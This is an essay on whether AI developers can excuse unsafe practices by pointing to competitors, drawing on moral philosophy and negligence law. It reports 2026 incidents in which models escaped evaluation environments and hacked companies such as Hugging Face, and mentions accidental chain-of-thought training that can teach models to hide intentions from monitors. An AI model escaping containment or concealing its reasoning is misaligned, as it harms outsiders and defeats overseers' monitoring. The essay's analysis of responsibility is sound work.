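# Industry-wide standards and individual responsibility for unsafe practices in AI development

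## What does a developer claim when it says that others do the same?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models nearly as capable. There are few of them, they compete closely, and they share many practices, including some that outsiders consider unsafe. When critics fault one developer for such a practice, it often defends itself by saying that its competitors do the same. The strength of that defence depends on how responsibility is divided between a company and its industry.

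OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used this defence in November 2026, when Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued it over an incident in July. OpenAI had been testing its models in an evaluation environment, a computer set-up meant to be sealed off from the outside world. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to the CBS News article *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

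Pusateri said that the other labs had all identified the problem, not that they had done the same, although several had by then reported break-ins by their own models. Taken literally, his statement helps Bonta, because if every major lab had seen the danger, OpenAI could see it too. The reply is persuasive as a complaint about being singled out. Elon Musk's companies faced a similar situation in January 2026, when the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X over undressed images of people that its users had made with the chatbot Grok. Someone asked in a post why Ofcom was not looking at other AI platforms, and Musk answered that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to a BBC report that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

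Complaints like these are about whether the enforcer is fair. An official who pursues one offender out of five may owe the public an explanation, but the one pursued is still an offender. For competitors' conduct to excuse the practice itself, the developer must be claiming something more, and it might plausibly mean any of four things.

### Four claims in one phrase

The simplest claim is that the practice is normal and therefore not blameworthy. This defense works only if competitors do the same thing in the respects that matter, and cases that look alike can differ in those respects. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies, its rival Anthropic disclosed that its own models had too. But BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) lists clear differences between the two cases. Human error had left Anthropic's models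 connected to the internet, while OpenAI's models found and exploited an unknown software flaw to get online.

Common practice is some evidence of reasonable practice if the companies each weighed the danger and came to the same view. It is very poor evidence if they copied one another or all avoided the same expense. The comparison also has to be with the right companies, because what is normal among AI developers may look careless in a neighbouring industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports the view of Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a mainstream cybersecurity company could face lawsuits for mistakes like these. Such firms routinely run dangerous tools in sealed environments, and people expect them to keep those environments sealed.

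A developer may instead mean that someone else would do it anyway, so its own restraint would make no difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came close to saying this in early 2026, when the company withdrew a 2023 promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes him telling an interviewer that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The claim holds only if a competitor would do the same thing about as soon and with about as much harm. The developer's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what others would create anyway, would then be close to zero. That is sometimes believable about a new capability that several companies are within months of reaching, but not about a lapse in one company's own laboratory. If OpenAI's models had not attacked Hugging Face, for example, no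 rival's models would have done so instead. Even if the developer is right about its competitors, it still has to show that responsibility depends on the difference an act makes.

Kaplan also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a separate claim, that a company that stopped would lose to those that did not. It describes a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back but each loses by holding back alone. A developer making this claim can admit that its restraint would do some good, but argue that it would lose too much. That loss has to be real and out of proportion to the danger avoided. To serve as a moral excuse rather than a commercial explanation, it also has to matter to someone besides the shareholders.

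Anthropic answers that last point in its revised policy, arguing that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related case in October 2026 in a public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that it can do so far more effectively from the frontier. His argument depends on evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example.

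The same reply also weakens any sweeping version of the claim. Amodei listed measures from the past year that had been very costly to Anthropic commercially, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, yet Anthropic remained a leading developer throughout. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg drew the general conclusion in September 2026 that every lab can act on safety on its own, as Meta did when it delayed its Muse agent to strengthen security. Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown at the time, and delaying one product costs far less than halting the training of new models. His example is therefore good evidence that developers can afford some restraint, but little evidence that they can afford the most expensive kinds.

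The defence also requires that the developer did not help to create the competitive pressure it cites. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies fail this condition. He told Axios that they stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place" (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, 2026). The charge fits some companies better than others. Amodei's list of costly measures, for example, also included support for California's AI safety law.

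Finally, a developer may mean that no standard ruled the practice out. This claim holds only if no rule covered the conduct, including rules written for other industries, and the developer could not have recognised the danger without one. Both conditions look doubtful for the test failures of 2026. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the failures to faulty testing environments that cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented. Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The claim is more plausible for new dangers, where competent people still disagree about what precaution to take.

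### One release, judged four ways

Two of these claims depend on what others do and what the rules are, and the answers depend on which yardstick is used. *Industry custom* is what most companies in an industry do, whether or not anyone has said they should. A *shared standard* is a written statement of what all companies of a given kind must or should do. A *safety framework* is a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. *Law* binds a company whether or not it agreed, and the state can enforce it, so a statute is in effect a legally binding shared standard.

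The same conduct can look quite different depending on what the developer means by this claim. In July 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a safety report. Such a report, usually called a system card or model card, describes how the developer tested a model for dangers and what it found.

xAI departed from the custom of at least its closest rivals. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that customarily publish such documents, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", as Al-Sibai recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had "issues" of their own. Both had released models before publishing the reports.

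The custom of publishing safety results also looks weaker in China. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results out by launch day. The firm gave no matching figure for American companies, and many of the 857 may have been minor models, so the count does not measure a gap between the two countries. But a Chinese developer that releases a model without a safety report can truthfully say that the companies around it do the same, a claim that would be much harder to make in California.

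Shared standards give a different answer again, because it matters who signed. Several companies had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their most powerful new models, and xAI was not publicly among them. It did join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which include disclosing a model's capabilities and being open about risk assessments, as Fortune noted in *xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*. So xAI could not say that no standard applied. At most it could say that nobody was in a position to enforce the one it had accepted. (An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.)

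Whether a developer has violated its safety framework depends on what it promised. A company that promised to publish test results with every model breaks its word by releasing one without them, whatever its rivals do, but a company that never made that promise does not. The developer can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to stop training.

The law changed after Grok 4 came out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish what the act requires, according to the National Law Review's *California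 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Every frontier developer must now publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the basic contents as a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use, none of which is a safety finding. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that only large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller frontier developer could therefore release a model in 2026 with no safety results, obey this part of the act, and still fall short of what its leading competitors customarily do.

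### Blame, liability and repair

People who call a developer "responsible" may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is to blame because it acted badly, given what it knew and could have done. They may mean that it is legally liable for harm, so a court can make it pay or change its conduct. Liability often depends on negligence, which means causing harm by taking less care than the law expects (the "standard of care"). Or they may mean that the developer has to repair the damage and make sure it does not happen again.

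Bonta has used the first two together. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which announced the subpoena in October, states that AI companies have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks. His later lawsuit has elements of all three. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI points to repairs already under way, including technical reports and stronger safeguards.

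A company can accept financial responsibility without accepting blame. In 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states over the design of Facebook and Instagram, but admitted no wrongdoing.

Competitors' conduct affects each kind of responsibility differently. It may soften blame if it made the danger harder to see or the alternative harder to choose. In court it can count as evidence of ordinary caution, though American judges ask what was reasonable and can find a common practice negligent, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability*. It has almost no bearing on the duty to put things right. A company whose models have broken into a stranger's servers has to help clean up, however many others have done the same. If anything, a common fault adds to the duty, because rivals need to hear of it. Anthropic found break-ins by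 its own models, the earliest from April, only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look.

### The problem of many hands

A fault shared by many companies can leave nobody feeling responsible. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the mechanism, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still held that individuals can be responsible, and he argued for judging each person by their own contribution.

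The problem can begin inside a single company. For at least the second time, Anthropic accidentally let its training process reward or penalise a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action. This happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Such training can teach a model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside critic suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody had the job of checking them all. The critic estimates that a reasonably reliable check would take a couple of person-weeks. If that is right, the check was missing because nobody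 was assigned to it, rather than because it required too much work.

Contractors increase the number of parties involved. When one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test, Meta attributed the open internet connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm running the test, and compared the incident to earlier ones at other companies. Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Both statements may well be accurate, but neither identifies anyone who should have checked the connection.

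The effect is stronger across a whole industry, since each company can look at the others and find itself no worse. Critics seem unfair if they name one company, but if they name the whole industry they address nobody who can act. However, Thompson was describing many people contributing to a single outcome, and much of what AI developers have in common does not fit that description. When five companies each fail to seal their own test environments, there are five separate failures, and each company could have prevented its own. Thompson's description fits the speed of the race much better, because every developer adds to the pressure on the rest and none could remove it alone.

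## Is it ever a moral excuse that everyone does it?

Philosophers distinguish a justification, which shows that an act wasn't wrong in the circumstances, from an excuse, which reduces the blame someone deserves for a wrong act. A developer that says its competitors do the same could be offering either, though the justification is the more ambitious claim. The ethicist Ronald Green defended a limited version of the justification in a 1991 article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, "When Is 'Everyone's Doing It' a Moral Justification?"

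Green considered behaviour that is widespread in business but less than ideal. He proposed five conditions under which its prevalence justifies a company in joining in, and called them prima facie, meaning that other moral considerations can still outweigh them. Loosely paraphrased, they concern what a company would lose by holding back alone, how its choice would affect what other companies do, and the harm that the behaviour causes. Under such a test, the number of companies doing something matters only because a company may lose more and achieve less by abstaining when many others take part.

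The point that people who behave well alone put themselves at a disadvantage is much older than business ethics. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man who kept his promises where nobody else did would only make himself a prey to others. On this view, people owe fair dealing to those they can expect to return it.

The philosopher Richard De George (1991) was unpersuaded that people are excused for doing something because everyone does it. In *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, he remarks that children try this argument on their parents without success, and that business people use it to defend paying bribes in countries where everyone else pays them. He adds that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men lived there, but did not plead that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

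Abraham's example counts against the view that numbers alone make an act right, which Green did not hold. Bribery is a harder case for him. A company that refuses to pay may lose the contract without making the country any less corrupt, so it can plausibly say that refusing is costly and futile. If bribery is still wrong, the reason must be the harm to the citizens who live under bribed officials. Green's reply to De George, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), refers readers to his reading of Kant's categorical imperative as a "legislative" idea. A legislator would ask whether to adopt a public rule that let any company pay bribes whenever its competitors did. The prevalence of bribery is then a poor reason to permit it, because the rule would keep it prevalent.

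### A flattering score and a leaky test

Some common practices in AI pass a test like Green's. Suppose developers announce new models with benchmark results from whichever test set-up gives the highest scores. If only one developer used the plain set-up, its model would look worse than equally good rivals, and some customers would choose wrongly. Other developers would have no reason to follow, since they would gain from the difference. The harm from the practice is modest, because serious buyers run their own tests. So the developer can probably justify publishing the higher score, as long as it also describes the set-up. Competition justifies a practice only to the extent that it forces a company to adopt it, and describing the set-up would put the developer at very little disadvantage.

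In 2026, several developers tested their models' hacking skills in evaluation environments that they had not properly sealed. Sealing an environment takes engineers' time and may delay a release, but it does not threaten the company's survival. It can also prevent attacks on strangers, because no rival's models would attack the same victims instead. For these reasons, a company cannot excuse the practice by pointing out that others do it too.

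Hobbes's argument from fairness also separates the two cases. It applies among people who are breaking the same rule, so rivals who inflate their own scores can hardly complain when another developer does it too. But OpenAI had a duty not to endanger Hugging Face, which had done nothing to release it from that duty. Customers are also outsiders to the rule-breaking, so the developer in the first example owes them a description of the set-up.

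The race to train more capable models is harder to judge than either example. It endangers outsiders, as a leaky test does, but a developer that stopped might lose its place in the industry and change little. Developers in that position tend to argue that someone else would train the models anyway.

### If I don't, someone else will

Bernard Williams presented the best-known test of the argument that someone else will do the work anyway in a 1973 essay criticising utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons, and the colleague replies that the research will continue without him. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who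 lacks his scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

A utilitarian has to say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this was not obvious and probably not right. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, which we don't have for what other people do if we stand aside. Ignoring that difference means asking George to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make it useful to do so.

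Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams conceded that Jim should probably shoot. A developer that defends its work by predicting that its rivals would cause a catastrophe has a weaker case than Jim. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, because the firing squad is standing in front of him, whereas the developer is guessing what its rivals would do over several years, and it profits if it guesses that they will be reckless.

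In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover separated the argument that my contribution is too small to matter from the argument that someone else would take my place, which people often treat as one. To answer the first, he imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of the hundred villagers, which adds up to one whole lunch.

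Glover had more sympathy than Williams for the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, since he cared more about outcomes than about avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing. But he insisted on counting all the effects of a refusal, including its influence on other people. A scientist who turns down weapons work may lead colleagues to reconsider, even if the refusal doesn't stop the project.

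In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act is wrong only when it leaves someone worse off, neither has done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He takes the relevant group to be the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

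Parfit's example answers a developer whose only defense is that its rivals would have produced the same danger. If the three leading developers could together have avoided that danger, none of them escapes blame by pointing to the other two. But many developers claim that their participation makes the outcome better, whereas neither of Parfit's gunmen helps the victim by firing. The example does not settle how to judge a developer who makes that claim, just as it does not settle how to judge someone who joins a firing squad in order to miss.

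In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on taking part in a harm rather than on making a difference to it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved thousands of airmen. Almost none of them individually affected the size of the firestorm, but Kutz holds each accountable for what they did together because each intended to do his part in the raid. He considers accountability weaker and harder to establish when people cause harm without a common plan, as drivers do when they pollute the air.

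Rival developers are more like the drivers. They share no plan and would mostly prefer to have no rivals, so Kutz's main principle gives little reason to hold one accountable for another's models. But people within a single company do share a plan, so an engineer who trains a model cannot disown what the company does with it just because the company would have trained it without them.

### The best case for going ahead

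The most candid defence of the excuse is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written for years about the risks of AI, explains there why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also thinks that, on present knowledge, the benefits do not justify the risk, and that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

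If that possibility is real, a careful developer may do more good by staying in the race, as Amodei also argues. It can show others how to test for danger, share credible evidence of what it finds, and support regulation from a position that makes governments listen. Carlsmith thinks the industry would be worse without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like, because another competitor also speeds up the race.

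He attaches conditions that companies tend to leave out. He writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. A developer that relies on the argument should be ready to join a collective effort to restrain all developers, since that would remove the reason for going ahead. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

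Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, judges the developers more severely. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company with a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, except that the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström doubts that medical rules of informed consent can apply to a whole population, because giving everyone a veto would block almost any large project. But he argues that developers still need democratic consent, which they do not have.

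Ignorance cannot explain their conduct, since Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both spoken publicly about the possibility of catastrophe. Häggström suggests four other explanations. The leaders may think that someone else will develop the technology if they do not, or that humanity will be safer if their own company develops it first. They may also be overconfident that they can solve the safety problems in time, or be responding to ordinary market incentives. He thinks that all four contribute, but stresses that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. He compares a developer that follows market incentives because others would do the same to a player who always defects instead of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a collective action problem.

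The comparison to a player who always defects, even when the other would cooperate, fits some developers better than others. A developer that would stop if its rivals stopped, and that works to bring this about, is acting more defensibly. The obvious test is what a developer does when there is a chance of agreement. According to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk both said in September that they agreed with Amodei's proposal for an industry-wide slowdown. Saying so is easy, though, and these companies were still competing hard at the time.

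Häggström's history of the companies is more damaging to the idea that a particular developer is the safest one to win. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but did not trust DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each time somebody acted on this distrust, the race gained another competitor and the next group had more to fear, although one of these groups may have been right about the others.

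Risks also accumulate across developers, which each developer overlooks if it considers only its own contribution. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest risk of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Aaronson set his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time, because every developer could then apply it to every release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A company that calls its own share of the risk acceptable therefore has to state how many other risky releases it assumes there will be.

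### Should the staff leave?

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. His description of Anthropic, quoted in IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, is close to Häggström's second explanation: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

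Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

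A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked others to follow Coxon. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all the access that employees have to information and resources. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument from rivals outright. China must not get there first, people say, and each American company believes that it alone will use the technology morally. In Bengio's view no country and no company is ready to build such systems safely, so it matters much less who wins. (Bengio also has a post to offer them, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and says that it needs people.)

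The usual reply, which George's colleague made, is that if a careful person leaves, a less careful one will take the job. This reply is stronger for a safety researcher who checks whether a model is deceiving its testers, because a careless successor could miss something important. It is much weaker for someone in Coxon's position, because pretraining makes models more capable, and a successor who was worse at it would, if anything, slow the company down.

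The reply also assumes that a departure only creates a vacancy, but Coxon's did more. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post and grew further when company heads called for a slowdown. Glover wanted people to count this kind of effect. Other resignations may not do the same, however. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time current employees publicly backed the claims, and Hubinger and Marks could do so only because they had stayed.

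If all careful employees stay because they fear who might replace them, they have little leverage, since their employer can count on keeping them whatever it does. They would have more if they acted together, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than several hundred. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research, which they could do without resigning. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had instead accepted the race as a fact and concentrated on making their own part of the work as safe as possible.

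A person can also leave a developer and keep working on AI safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He believes that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had escaped an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, a careful employee can improve one company's work but can do little about the pressure on all of them, and an outside evaluator has a better chance of influencing the other companies.

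None of this shows that everyone should leave. Carlsmith holds that a person may do good inside a company that does harm overall, and Hubinger's work at Anthropic seems right to him. Under Kutz's principle, that person would still be accountable for the shared project. Carlsmith seems to accept something similar, since he wants everyone who joins Anthropic to face the fact that it could play a part in human extinction.

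The argument for staying is dangerously convenient for those who stay. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Carlsmith worries about doing the same, and about the influence of salary and shares, so he set terms before he started. He manages his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job stops him from writing publicly about AI as much as he wants to.

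## Does following industry practice protect a developer in court?

In American courts, following industry practice can help a developer's case but rarely wins it. The usual claim against a developer whose AI system has hurt someone is negligence, which is part of tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries that others have caused them. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists what the claimant has to prove: the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking too little care, and so caused an injury of a kind that courts compensate. To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote or unforeseeable a result. The claimant has to show that all this is more likely than not.

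In a negligence case, competitors' conduct matters mainly to whether the developer breached its duty of care. The duty itself is seldom disputed, because modern courts recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. A claim also requires an injury, which rules out many complaints regardless of what competitors do. For example, when Anthropic accidentally trained on its model's chain of thought, nobody could have won a negligence claim just because the mistake was risky.

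When courts decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, industry custom helps the plaintiff more than the developer. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But under a rule best known from a case about two tugboats, a developer that follows those customs can still be found in breach if the whole industry takes too little care.

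### Two tugs and their radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in good weather around midnight on 8 March. It was the last refuge before New York. The next day a gale caught them off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, its pumps failed, and both barges sank on 10 March after their crews had got off.

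Four other tugs with similar tows had left on the same afternoon, and all four had sheltered at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard the weather reports that a station at Arlington broadcast by radio twice a day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the captains and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose*, whose radio was home-made, admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports.

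The owners of the coal and the barges blamed the tugs. The tugs' owner replied that it had no duty, under statute or otherwise, to provide radios. It was right about the statute, which covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people.

At trial in *The T.J. Hooper* (Southern District of New York, 1931), custom counted against the tugs. A captain testifying for their side said that 90% of coastwise tugs had good radios. Judge Coxe found that using radios was almost universal, and concluded that the owner had a duty to supply sets that worked.

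On appeal, the influential judge Learned Hand read the evidence differently. He found that only one towing company equipped its tugs with radios, while the others at most relied on their crews to have them. This strengthened the owner's defense, since it had followed the usual practice. But in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand wrote that although reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt new devices. Courts, not the trade, must ultimately set the standard, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held the owner liable because a suitable radio cost little, was fairly reliable if maintained, and gave crews warnings they could get in no other way.

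Hand did not need that sentence about universal disregard to decide the case. He noted that there was no custom either way, since some tugs had radios and some did not, and that a court can then simply say that those who thought the device necessary were right. This narrower reasoning may matter more for AI, because frontier developers rarely all neglect the same precaution. When one developer voluntarily takes a precaution, a jury has evidence that it was available and affordable, which weakens the defence of every competitor that did not take it.

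Hand did use other people's conduct as evidence. He treated the captains who had taken shelter as impartial experts acting on their own opinion. He also acknowledged that they had partly followed each other's example, which makes their four decisions to shelter somewhat weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

One of the precedents he cited was *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903). A conductor sent Behymer, a brakeman with three months' experience, onto the icy roofs of freight cars to release the brakes. The engine picked up the cars and stopped suddenly, Behymer's trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The trial judge told the jury to consider what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, but the railway argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the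 U.S. Supreme Court, thought the point hardly needed discussion. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", he wrote, but the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

A developer with a leaky test environment could tell a jury how its competitors run their tests, but it could not expect the judge to instruct the jury that this comparison decides the case.

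### When is a precaution worth its cost?

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand offered a way to judge precautions without relying on custom. In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbourmaster carelessly adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York harbour. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak before it sank. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving nobody aboard.

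Earlier decisions offered no general rule. In one of them, from 1843, a judge had held a schooner liable for breaking loose with nobody aboard, even though it was the custom in that harbour to leave ships unattended. Hand proposed that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when

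*B* < *P* × *L*.

He held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could spend $2 million to check that an evaluation environment has no route to the internet. Without the check, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model will get out and cause $500 million of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. This is more than the check costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent. The check would be worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 250 ($2 million ÷ $500 million).

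This calculation assumes the check would prevent every escape. If it prevented only a third, it would avoid about $1.7 million of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip it. The developer would then have to consider whether another precaution was a better use of the money.

The formula does not include what competitors do. If every other developer skips the check, it still costs $2 million and still prevents $5 million of expected harm. Their experience does affect the estimate of *P*, but here it raises the estimate, which weakens the defense. After models from several companies broke into other people's systems in 2026, no developer could plausibly treat such an escape as a remote possibility.

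A developer might also argue that the cost of the check includes the customers it would lose during the delay, which could raise the burden from $2 million to $50 million. Courts have two good reasons to be wary of this argument. The customers that one developer loses go to another, so much of this cost is not a loss to society. And if courts require the check from everyone, competitors will face the same delay, and most of the disadvantage will disappear. If courts instead excused each developer because of pressure from its competitors, they would help preserve the collective action problem that creates that pressure.

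The loss *L* also includes harm to everyone, not just what the company would have to pay. A developer with $100 million in assets cannot pay $500 million in damages. Its own expected loss in the example is only $1 million, so it would save money by skipping a $2 million check it has a legal duty to carry out. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability cannot give a company a financial incentive to prevent harms larger than it could pay for.

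Even Hand gave custom some weight. He left open whether a barge needs someone aboard at night, and suggested that custom might properly decide the question. But barge owners had far more experience of nights in the harbour than developers have of testing models that can hack, so developers' customs deserve less weight.

### Are AI developers like doctors?

Courts have traditionally given doctors and lawyers more deference than tug owners. A professional is usually negligent only if they depart from the established customs of the profession. Choi explains that where the profession is divided, following a minority school of thought is enough to avoid liability for negligence, even if everyone else strongly disagrees with it. If this rule applied to AI developers, showing that others do the same would be close to a complete defence.

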